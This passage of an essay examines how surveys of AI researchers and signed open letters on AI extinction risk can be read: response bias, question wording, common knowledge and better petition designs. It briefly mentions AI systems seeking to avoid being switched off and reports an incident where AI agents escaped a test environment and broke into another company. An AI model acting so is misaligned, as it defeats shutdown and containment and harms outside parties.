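Wording affected forecast dates far more. In aggregate, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Many respondents probably had no settled opinion and formed one as they read the question.

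The same could be true of extinction. Grace and colleagues mention a study by Karger and others in which college graduates gave answers almost a million times lower when the question came with examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods, points out that someone who really means 0.0001% would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%. It also notes that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. Both replies are reasonable, but only an experiment that gave AI researchers similar examples would settle the matter.

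It is also unclear how much of the 5% refers to extinction. Someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction and a 4% chance that machines permanently take power from humans should answer 5%. AI Impacts concedes that the part for literal extinction may be small, since some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments. The survey question therefore covered a wider danger than the extinction statement, which mentions only extinction.

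The results of the 2024 survey were still "coming soon" when Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote the FAQ. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for human opinion. The median probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so it may not have moved much since. But their views on other aspects of AI can change quickly. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier.

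### A danger that few researchers worry about most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that surveys asking researchers for predictions hide how uncertain the researchers are and how much their views differ. They also object that AI Impacts treated researchers as experts with privileged knowledge of the future. In their own survey, run from University College London in June and July 2024, they asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words.

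The survey team found 165,226 authors of AI papers in an online archive and invited a random sample of 99,516, without offering payment. People started 7,595 surveys and completed 5,318, and the team analysed 4,260 of them.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their London survey, counting everyone who started it. AI Impacts puts that rate at 4%, counting only the responses that O'Donovan's team analysed, and compares it with 15% for its own survey, which counts everyone who entered any answer. Counting people who started, the rates are 15% for AI Impacts and 7.6% for the London survey; counting people who finished, they are 14% and 5.3%. The AI Impacts response rate was therefore two to three times as high as the London survey's, not almost four times as high, as the AI Impacts comparison suggests.

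The London team sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, up to three per answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk made up 3.4%, or about 126 answers. Related worries, such as alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%), had their own categories. Including these brings the total to at most 8.4%, so the finding that few researchers put such dangers first doesn't depend on how narrowly the team defined existential risk.

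This result is compatible with AI Impacts' median of 5%, because the 5% is a probability and the 3.4% is a share of people. Suppose 100 researchers all put the risk of extinction at 5%, but are certain that AI will spread misinformation and worry about that most. The median is 5%, but nobody names extinction as their chief worry. If instead three of them put the risk at 90% and name it as their chief worry, while the other 97 put it at zero, then 3% name it but the median is zero.

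AI Impacts' survey shows that the two results are compatible. When respondents rated how much concern 11 possible problems deserved, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other problem. The same pool of respondents gave a median probability of at least 5% for an outcome as bad as extinction.

The London team went further in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering the title's question by saying that their survey "suggests not". But an answer about a researcher's chief worry can't show that the researcher is unconcerned about extinction. People who worry more about misinformation could still sign the extinction statement. The survey is, however, good evidence against anyone who cites the statement to show that extinction is what AI researchers fear most.

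Many researchers are also both optimistic and concerned about AI. In the London survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. In AI Impacts' survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. A signed statement that only warned about AI, or only praised it, would leave out part of what such people think.

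### Agreement with opposing statements

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how much they agreed with nine statements. Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship. In total, 111 people (about 10%) responded.

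Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements if the same people answered both questions. A respondent could hold both views by thinking that the risks are exaggerated but still serious enough for researchers to be concerned about.

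If the two statements had been petitions, and everyone in the sample had signed whichever they agreed with, one would have had about 85 names and the other about 48. At least 22 people would have signed both. Both organisers could have announced that AI experts supported them, and readers would probably have missed the overlap and assumed that the signers belonged to opposing camps.

The percentages are rough, because with 111 respondents even a perfectly random sample could easily be 8 or 9 percentage points off. Ten respondents were safety researchers, who mostly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated, while the average academic and the average industry respondent leaned slightly towards it. Leaving out these ten could lower the 77% only to about 75%. However, Field acknowledges that other people with an interest in safety may also have been more likely to respond, and excluding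 the safety researchers doesn't correct for that.

Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety research tended to be less worried, and suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Knowing the term correlated weakly (0.23) with rejecting the claim that risks are overstated, and worry could lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

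### How the answer depends on who answers

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed the attendees. The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. This is five times AI Impacts' median, but the questions differed. The summit's question covered a shorter period than most versions of AI Impacts' question. It also included causes other than AI, which would tend to raise the answers.

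*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, the audience's median answer to a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question was between 40% and 60%. Some of the difference from AI Impacts' result may come from the altered wording and from progress in AI since 2023. But people who attend an event about existential risk are also likely to be more worried than most.

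Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave much lower answers. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, mentions a 2022 study in which 88 superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
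|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 1,321 published AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| 59 attendees of the summit, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Audience of the Harvard event | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 40–60% |

The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the answers clearly depend a great deal on who is asked. The median for the summit's attendees isn't an estimate of what AI researchers in general think, because people who consider the risk negligible seldom choose to work on reducing it. The attendees may still be right, and they have probably thought about the subject more than most AI researchers have.

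### Survey questions close to the signed texts

Some survey questions come close to what the signed statements say, which allows a rough check on how widely researchers share the signers' views.

Grace and colleagues summarise a 2022 survey of researchers who study language and computing. Like the extinction statement, the survey compared AI risk with nuclear war, asking whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of the 327 respondents, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. They made up only 5% of the target population of 6,323, so the result is weak evidence of what the rest thought. Someone who disagreed could still have signed the extinction statement a year later, for instance because they expected the danger to come after 2100. But most of these respondents would presumably have rejected the Center for AI Safety's headline, which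 put the risk "on scale with nuclear war".

The extinction statement's claim about priorities is closer to a question that 1,329 of AI Impacts' respondents answered in 2023. About 70% thought that society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016. AI Impacts defined such research broadly, including work on making algorithms easier for people to interpret. A researcher could favour more of this research without thinking about extinction or believing that it should be a global priority. The result shows that support for work on AI's risks extends well beyond the people who sign warnings, but it does not show that 70% of researchers would have signed the extinction statement.

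The best survey comparison for the pause letter is a question about which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. In October 2023, about 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Only 5% chose "much slower", the answer closest to a pause. The letter's thousands of signatures could not show that researchers were so evenly divided.

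Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. If the two surveys reached similar people, that is a large increase from 35%. However, slowing the development of the most powerful systems is a narrower demand than slowing AI progress as a whole, so some people who chose the current speed in 2023 might have supported it then too.

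Polls of the public are a better comparison for the Superintelligence Statement, which anyone could sign. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of this. Such a poll can test a claim about public support, but it isn't evidence of what experts think.

### Researchers who declined to answer

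Survey respondents select themselves too. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received AI Impacts' 2023 invitation, read the questions and declined. He said in Scientific American's article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume machines will one day outperform people at every task, an assumption some researchers doubt.

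If many sceptics did not respond, the survey overstates how worried the field is. Response rates can also differ for reasons unrelated to opinion. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She thought people who get fewer emails, such as junior researchers, would be more likely to respond.

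Mitchell also criticised the choice of conferences, which left out those that focus on ethics and AI. This would be a problem even if everyone had responded, because the choice determined which researchers were eligible for the survey.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He thought it encouraged baseless speculation about extinction without explaining how extinction could happen. But a sceptic who answers a survey can give a low estimate that counts as much as anyone else's, whereas a sceptic who signs a petition adds support to a view they reject.

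### How large the bias could be

Roughly 40% of respondents to AI Impacts' survey put the risk at 10% or more. The share across the whole field would be lower if these researchers were more likely than others to respond, and higher if they were less likely.

- If the worried were three times as likely to respond, the true share is 18%. In a field of 1,100 researchers, 200 might be worried and 900 unworried. If 30% of the worried and 10% of the unworried respond, the survey gets 60 worried and 90 unworried people, so 40% of its respondents are worried.
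- If the unworried were three times as likely to respond, the true share is 67%. In a field of 900, 600 might be worried and 300 unworried. If 10% of the worried and 30% of the unworried respond, the survey again gets 60 worried and 90 unworried people.

The overall response rates in these examples are 14% and 17%, close to AI Impacts' 15%. A response rate this low is therefore compatible with a large bias in either direction, but it doesn't show that there is one. If worried and unworried researchers were equally likely to respond, the survey's estimate of the share who are worried would be accurate at any response rate.

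A threefold difference in response rates is probably too large for a survey whose invitation didn't mention risk. The largest demographic gap AI Impacts reports is for women, who responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate. If opinion made the same difference, so that one group was 1.5 times as likely to respond as the other, the true share would be 31% or 50%, depending on which group responded more. But opinion could affect response rates more than gender does, especially among people who dislike the organisation running the survey.

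### AI Impacts' attempts to reduce and measure it

AI Impacts described the topic in its invitation as "the future of AI progress", so that people couldn't easily decide whether to take part based on their views about extinction. It sent reminders and offered $50 or an equivalent donation. It had first tested the payment on a small group, which responded at a substantially higher rate than a similar group that was offered nothing. Payment should reduce self-selection by opinion because it gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part.

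About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. So sceptics didn't leave in large numbers when they came to the questions about extinction.

Some people, like Dietterich, read the first questions and left without answering any. AI Impacts estimates that about 15% of those who looked at the questions did this. Even if all of them would have put the risk below 10%, including them would lower the share who put it at 10% or more only from 40% to 34%, so refusals like Dietterich's can't explain most of the result. But this calculation doesn't cover the great majority of nonrespondents, who never looked at the questions.

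AI Impacts also looked up public details of many non-respondents to see which groups were underrepresented. Women were less likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the population, so their lower response rate had little effect. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. They gave higher estimates of the risk, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall estimate.

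AI safety researchers have the most obvious motive to respond. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the effects of machines smarter than humans. On the question that all respondents received, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Even if the 10.3% were all among that 58% and were removed, 53% of the remaining respondents would have given at least a 5% chance, so the median would still be at least 5%.

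AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", and their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% too. This is good evidence that enthusiasts didn't produce the result. But many of the answers are first impressions, so they are weaker evidence of how large the danger is. The comparison also can't show whether researchers who had thought about the subject and rejected the danger declined to take part when they recognised AI Impacts' name on the invitation.

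### Critics' remaining doubts

Some critics think a 15% response rate is too low, especially on a subject people feel strongly about, and point out that leading medical journals usually ask for at least 60%. Grace and colleagues reply with an analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. This shows that AI Impacts' response rate was normal for a large survey. But other large surveys may be biased too, so a normal rate doesn't make the result accurate.

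In a 2019 survey of authors at two of the same conferences, about 20% of the people contacted took part, and their median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts' 2016 survey also had a somewhat higher response rate than the one in 2023, but its median was 5%, so the 2019 result doesn't clearly show that the median falls when more people respond.

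Other critics distrust AI Impacts because some of its money comes from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs about AI vary more than people think, and that she had written about the arguments against expecting extinction. The funding is a reason to read the questions closely, but it doesn't explain why researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave a median of 5%.

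A better test would offer a random group of non-respondents far more than $50 and compare their answers with everyone else's. AI Impacts says it could still try much higher payments. In 2024 it asked people who didn't want to take part for their reasons, but only 12 out of tens of thousands replied. Two of the 12 wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, but 12 replies are too few to estimate anything.

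### What the survey adds to the lists

Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the survey establishes little more than a list of signatures does. Of the people AI Impacts contacted, 15% responded, and 40% of those were worried, so worried respondents make up 6% of everyone contacted. If none of the other 85% were worried, the true share would be 6%, and if all of them were, it would be 91%. For Pacing the Frontier, the corresponding bounds were about 4% and 100%.

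Even a weak assumption makes the survey much more informative. Worried and unworried researchers received the same invitation and offer of payment, and could answer the same questions. If neither group was more than three times as likely to respond as the other, between 18% and 67% of the field saw at least a 10% risk. A similar assumption can't narrow the bounds for a list of signatories, because people who disagree with a statement hardly ever sign it, so those who agree are vastly more likely to appear on the list.

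About 1,030 survey respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, far more than the roughly 200 AI scientists who may have been among the extinction statement's first signers. Some signers also took the survey, including Bengio and Hendrycks, whom Grace and colleagues thank by name. Even if all 200 had taken part and given at least 10%, 33% of the other respondents would still have done so. Concern about such outcomes therefore extended well beyond the signers, at least among the researchers who responded.

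These surveys are less useful for the question that Pacing the Frontier raises, because they cover published researchers rather than AI companies' staff. In the London survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. O'Donovan and colleagues expect that AI researchers' views could become harder to find out as companies take over more AI research and encourage secrecy.

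## What a signed statement can establish

A survey is usually better than a signed statement for finding out how many researchers hold a view. But some useful claims about opinion don't depend on what share of researchers agree, and a signed statement can support these, sometimes better than a survey can.

### Qualified supporters exist

One serious expert's signature can refute the claim that "no serious expert thinks this," regardless of the size of the field or how many people declined to sign. But the signer must be a real person who knows the subject and meant what the text says. Schneier's signature didn't meet the last condition, so the safest examples are people who have also explained their views elsewhere, such as Hinton and Bengio.

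One list can refute several versions of the claim, including that only outsiders to the field worry about extinction. A contributor to the online discussion *Statement on AI Extinction* pointed out that the signers included both authors of the standard textbook on AI, two authors of the one on deep learning and an author of the one on reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which refutes the claim that everyone in charge of building frontier systems expects to keep control of them.

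This is a low bar, because in a field of many thousands almost any opinion will have a few qualified supporters. Even the Dissent from Darwinism has biologists among its signers. But sceptics can question named supporters, which they can't do with anonymous survey respondents. Ng, who did not sign, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he was speaking with a few people who might explain the risk to him.

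### A minimum number of supporters

Genuine signatures also establish a minimum number of people who hold the view, without a headcount of the field. The reliability of that minimum depends on how well the organisers checked the names. For Pacing the Frontier, a cautious estimate would start with the 867 people named on the first day's list and subtract an allowance for those who signed without agreeing. If a tenth did so, about 780 remain.

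A minimum count is most useful for refuting a claim that hardly anyone holds a view. Hendrycks wanted to counter the idea that there were only "a handful of doomers". Even if a third of the first 350 signers of the extinction statement misread it or didn't mean it, more than 230 would be left, far more than a handful.

### Common knowledge

*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) distinguishes two reasons people with controversial views stay silent. Some misjudge what others privately think, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Others know that many people agree with them, but don't want to be identified as one of the few who speak out. An anonymous survey can correct the misjudgement, but it doesn't give people anyone to speak out with.

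Suppose 40 of the 100 researchers in a department privately worry about extinction, and each thinks they are almost alone. The department runs an anonymous survey and emails everyone the result. Each of the 40 then knows there are 39 others, but not who they are or whether they would speak up in a seminar. If the department's website listed the 40 names instead, each could see who the others were and would know that the others could see it too. Anyone who raised the subject could then expect support, and colleagues who might be inclined to laugh would know that.

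In *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*, Chwe describes a radio soap opera that seemed to influence villagers only if they heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings, where each listener knew that others had heard it too. A well-publicised survey can likewise make it common knowledge what percentage of respondents hold a view, and a list of signatories also makes it common knowledge who agrees.

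The stated purpose of the extinction statement was to show people worried about AI risk that others shared their concerns. According to Popular Science, Hendrycks, one of its organisers, said that many people "privately would express concerns about these things". His impression is weak evidence of how many such people there were. If he was right, they could see from the list that they were not alone, which made it safer to speak.

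Less famous names can be more useful for this purpose. A contributor to *Statement on AI Extinction* complained that the organisers were slow to publish new signatures. The contributor wrote that academics would benefit from knowing who at their own institution had signed, because most of them were unlikely to collaborate with Hinton, Russell or Hassabis.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed Pacing the Frontier because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits David Hume with the underlying idea, that people can act together only if they all know what behaviour to expect. An engineer at OpenAI might accept a slowdown only if Anthropic slowed down too, and an engineer at Anthropic might feel the same about OpenAI. Both can see from a joint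 list that they have counterparts at the other company, but they can't learn from it what either company will do, because employees can't make promises on their employer's behalf.

People disagree about how much common knowledge is worth without a plan. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who later signed Pacing the Frontier, called the Superintelligence Statement counterproductive because any workable version of its policy "would not feel nice to sign". Zvi recounts the argument that followed in *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence*. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people first need common knowledge that others care, and can then work out specific plans. Tegmark added that campaigners rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to implement. He is right, and this limits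 what common knowledge can achieve, but it isn't a reason to keep people ignorant of each other's views.

A list can also spread a false belief in a consensus. When Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed Pacing the Frontier, he wrote that he was "glad this is consensus across labs", although only about 4% of the staff of the three largest employers had signed. If everyone believes in a consensus that may not exist, researchers who disagree could each think they are alone and keep quiet. That would be the opposite of the misperception Hendrycks complained about.

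### Public commitment

A signature stays on record, so journalists and colleagues can quote it years later. Signatories can't easily deny having signed a short text, but they can easily say they meant something else by it. On the day the extinction statement came out, a contributor to *Statement on AI Extinction* called it a credible signal because none of the 350 signatories could later deny having said that AI could cause extinction. The same person later added that signatories "retain ways of backing out or minimizing their past involvement". Schneier did so within two days of the statement's release.

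The more specific a statement is, the more firmly it binds its signers. A signer of the extinction statement can support or oppose almost any AI law without contradicting it. A signer of Pacing the Frontier who later lobbied against government money for pacing tools would plainly contradict its request for that money. The same is true of OpenAI and Anthropic, which endorsed it as companies.

In October 2025, Zvi suggested asking the signers of the extinction statement to reaffirm it, because he thought many people had "gotten worse" on AI risk since 2023. Pacing the Frontier, a 2026 statement, provided a partial test. At least five of the first fifty people on the Center for AI Safety's page also signed it: Dario Amodei, Dawn Song, Anca Dragan, Wojciech Zaremba and Schulman. Schulman had signed the first statement as a co-founder of OpenAI, so he was still concerned after changing employers.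 But the texts differ, and most of the other 45 didn't work for a frontier company or may not have been asked, so their absence doesn't show that they have changed their minds.

### Evidence from surprise

A list of signatures should change a reader's opinion only as far as it differs from what the reader expected. Suppose a reader thinks support for pacing tools among AI company staff is equally likely to be wide or narrow. Suppose also that a letter has an 80% chance of collecting more than 1,000 names if support is wide and a 20% chance if it is narrow. When the letter passes 1,000 names, the probability that support is wide rises from 50% to 80%.

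A second reader was already 90% sure that support was wide. The same list, with the same likelihood ratio of 4, raises this reader's probability only to 97%. If the letter had fallen short of 1,000 names, the probability would have dropped to 69%. People who confidently expect a long list therefore learn much more if the letter falls short than if it succeeds.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point about progress in AI. People who can already predict that AI will improve a great deal should worry accordingly now, and their estimate of the danger probably shouldn't jump when the next model comes out.

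Readers also need to consider why a letter did better than expected. Its organisers may have been well connected, its wording may have been mild, or two large companies may have endorsed it. If those advantages would have brought in 1,000 names even with narrow support, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the unexpected result is mostly evidence about the campaign.

An individual name on a statement can be more surprising than the number of signatures. Ball's signature on Pacing the Frontier was unexpected because he had attacked the Superintelligence Statement nine months earlier. But he may not have changed his mind. He had objected that he didn't see how existing research could proceed under a ban that lasted until somebody proved superintelligence safe. Pacing the Frontier contains no ban, so he could sign it and still hold that objection. His signature shows that the new statement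 appealed to at least one critic of the old one.

### How Zvi and Kokotajlo updated

Zvi wrote the day after publication that Pacing the Frontier had noticeably increased his hope for humanity's survival, because of the letter's impact and because so many people had been willing to support it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped to organise the 2024 letter on the right to warn, quantified his reaction. He and his colleagues had recently published *AI 2040*, which sets out five ways for the United States to handle advanced AI, ranging from Plan D, racing ahead as fast as possible, to Plan S, shutting development down. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a slowdown agreed with China that each side can verify.

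Kokotajlo raised the probability of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered that of Plan D from 30% to 20%, according to an August 2026 Lawfare podcast. He called the statement and the companies' endorsements "really encouraging" because they amounted to "How about not plan D?"

These changes are modest. The new figure for Plan A corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, and the one for Plan D means the news was about 1.7 times as likely if the United States was not going to race. *AI 2040* puts the probability of Plan A at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded just before the statement came out. The three-point increase is small compared with that range. Kokotajlo himself called the numbers "just guesses".

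The statement caused at most part of the change. Kokotajlo said he was responding largely to that day's news, but also to other evidence from the previous two months. Lawfare's host linked the new numbers to an incident OpenAI had disclosed a week before the statement, in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

The numbers may also reflect both evidence about opinion and a prediction about politics. Kokotajlo learned that more than a thousand employees would support a request for pacing tools, and he may have expected the statement to influence governments and companies. Zvi presumed that both had contributed to Kokotajlo's update, as they had to his own.

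A signed statement can be good evidence of its signers' opinions without having any political effect. If the organisers had secretly shown the list to one person, that person would have learned as much about the signers' opinions as any newspaper reader, but policy would not have been affected. A forged list could change policy if everyone believed it, even though it would contain no information about opinion. A reader who wants to know what AI company employees think should therefore set aside any hope or fear about what the statement will achieve.

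Political effects are also harder to judge. One commenter on Zvi's post thought that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as the letter to OpenAI's board did, but that this one would not change US policy. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such letters very useful because they give officials cover to act. A letter can even have the opposite effect to the one its signers want. Zvi was at first happy that the pause letter existed, but now thinks he was wrong, because it weakened the extinction statement and opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI.

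### Reporting refusals and asking for probabilities

Organisers could make their lists much more informative, though this would usually mean a shorter list or a less impressive headline. The simplest improvement is to report how many people they invited, how many refused and how many didn't reply. Counting invitations raises the lower bound on the share who agree, as in the earlier example of 500 employees, and counting refusals adds an upper bound. If 200 of 400 invited scientists signed, 50 refused and 150 didn't reply, then between 50% and 88% of the 400 agree, assuming that every refusal meant disagreement.

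The organisers would have to keep proper records and count people who sign through a website separately, since nobody invited them. Opponents could also report that "half of the experts declined to sign", even if most of that half never opened the email. Publishing totals without the names of those who declined would at least avoid embarrassing anyone.

Organisers could also improve a statement by asking each signer for a probability. In the *Statement on AI Extinction* discussion, a contributor wanted the organisers to list specific risks, mark each as actual or theoretical, and ask the 300 "luminaries" to rate how probable they were. The answers would have shown whether a typical signer put extinction at 0.1% or 50%. But some people who would sign a sentence won't give a probability, and reporters would probably quote whichever number was most dramatic. A wide spread would also show how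 little the signers agree on. Organisers could reduce the reluctance to give a number by publishing the distribution without saying who gave which answer.

### The poll published with the Superintelligence Statement

When people can only sign a statement or ignore it, their signatures don't show differences in opinion that a choice of answers would reveal. The Future of Life Institute offered such a choice in a poll of 2,000 US adults, which it published three days before the Superintelligence Statement. The figures below come from the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and from Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, which gives the breakdown for superhuman AI.

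| When should companies develop it? | Superhuman AI | Expert-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 17% |
| Only once it is safe and controllable | 34% | 40% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |
| Other answers (the remainder) | 31% | 38% |

Everyone in the first two rows could have signed the Superintelligence Statement, a call for a ban until certain conditions are met. Their signatures would look the same, but the poll shows that almost half of them want no superhuman AI even if it is safe. It also shows that people are more willing to accept expert-level AI, which the statement does not cover.

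Tegmark got his figure of 95% of Americans who don't want a race to superintelligence by counting everyone who didn't choose the fastest option, including the 31% who didn't ask for a halt either. The 64% in the first two rows is a better measure of support for the statement, but it comes from only one poll, by an organisation that campaigns for the result, and the respondents read short descriptions of the technology before answering.

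The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* said that the breadth of the signatories "demonstrates that opinions are changing" and that the poll confirmed this. But the list and the poll date from the same month, and showing a change would require asking the same question at two different times.

A poll costs money and may produce a result the organiser dislikes. The institute could have put the same options to a random sample of AI researchers, but finding 40% support for a ban would have made it much harder to say that "experts want to ban it". An organiser who also offers an opposing statement for people to sign takes a similar risk and has to publicise a view they reject.

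### Ballots and conditional publication

A ballot of the whole workforce is the most informative design for a statement by employees. Cashman calls this a "credible poll". The organiser checks that every voter is eligible and publishes a certified count, but no names. The US National Labor Relations Board does something similar when it certifies a trade union after a majority vote. If 3,000 of a company's 5,000 employees voted and 2,100 said yes, between 42% and 82% of the workforce would agree, depending on the views of the 2,000 who didn't vote.

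Such a ballot requires a complete list of staff, which the employer may not want to hand over. The organiser also gives up the famous names that attract journalists, common knowledge of who agrees, and public commitment by individuals.

Cashman proposes a different design for people who are afraid to appear on a short list. In a "Social Assurance Contract", an independent administrator collects signatures privately and publishes them together once there are enough, for example 200 members of a university's faculty. If fewer people sign, the names stay private. Cashman models how favourable conditions are to speaking out as a single number. In one example, people sign an open letter when this number is above 0.643 and a conditional one when it is above 0.618, so they will sign the conditional letter in less favourable conditions. This advantage disappears if a longer list doesn't protect its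 signers, or if enough people would sign anyway to reach the threshold.

If names were published only once enough people had signed, more of those who agree with a statement would sign it, and the number of signatures would be closer to the number of people who agree. But if staff at ten companies tried this and only one group reached its threshold, the public wouldn't hear about the other nine attempts. Publishing how many people signed each failed statement, without their names, would solve that problem, but it could alert an employer that somebody had tried.

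The organiser may end up with nothing to publish, and has to persuade people that the scheme isn't a trick to collect names for their employer. Some people may also sign in bad faith and disown the text as soon as it appears. If 200 lasting supporters are enough to protect one another and up to 30 signers might withdraw, the threshold has to be 230, which is harder to reach.

### Asking signers and non-signers afterwards

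Researchers can also learn more from a list of signatures by contacting people after its publication. Struckman and Kupiec did this for the pause letter, but they contacted only signers, so they could learn what signatures meant but not how many other people agreed. Interviewing a random sample of non-signers would let researchers estimate that number. Suppose 500 of a company's 5,000 employees signed a statement, and researchers ask 200 randomly chosen non-signers whether they agree with it. If all 200 answer and 80 say yes, about 1,800 of the 4,500 non-signers agree. Adding the 500 signers gives about 2,300 people, or about 46% of the company. Asking the 200 whether they had heard of the statement in time to sign it would also distinguish people who didn't know about it from those who chose not to sign.

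In practice many of the 200 wouldn't answer, as AI Impacts found with its own surveys, though with so few people the researchers could spend more on reaching each one. The work is slow, and most of it comes after the news coverage has ended, when an organiser has little to gain from it. The results could also undermine the list. The Future of Life Institute would have found it awkward to publish, beside Vardi's name, his remark that he disagreed with almost every line of the pause letter.
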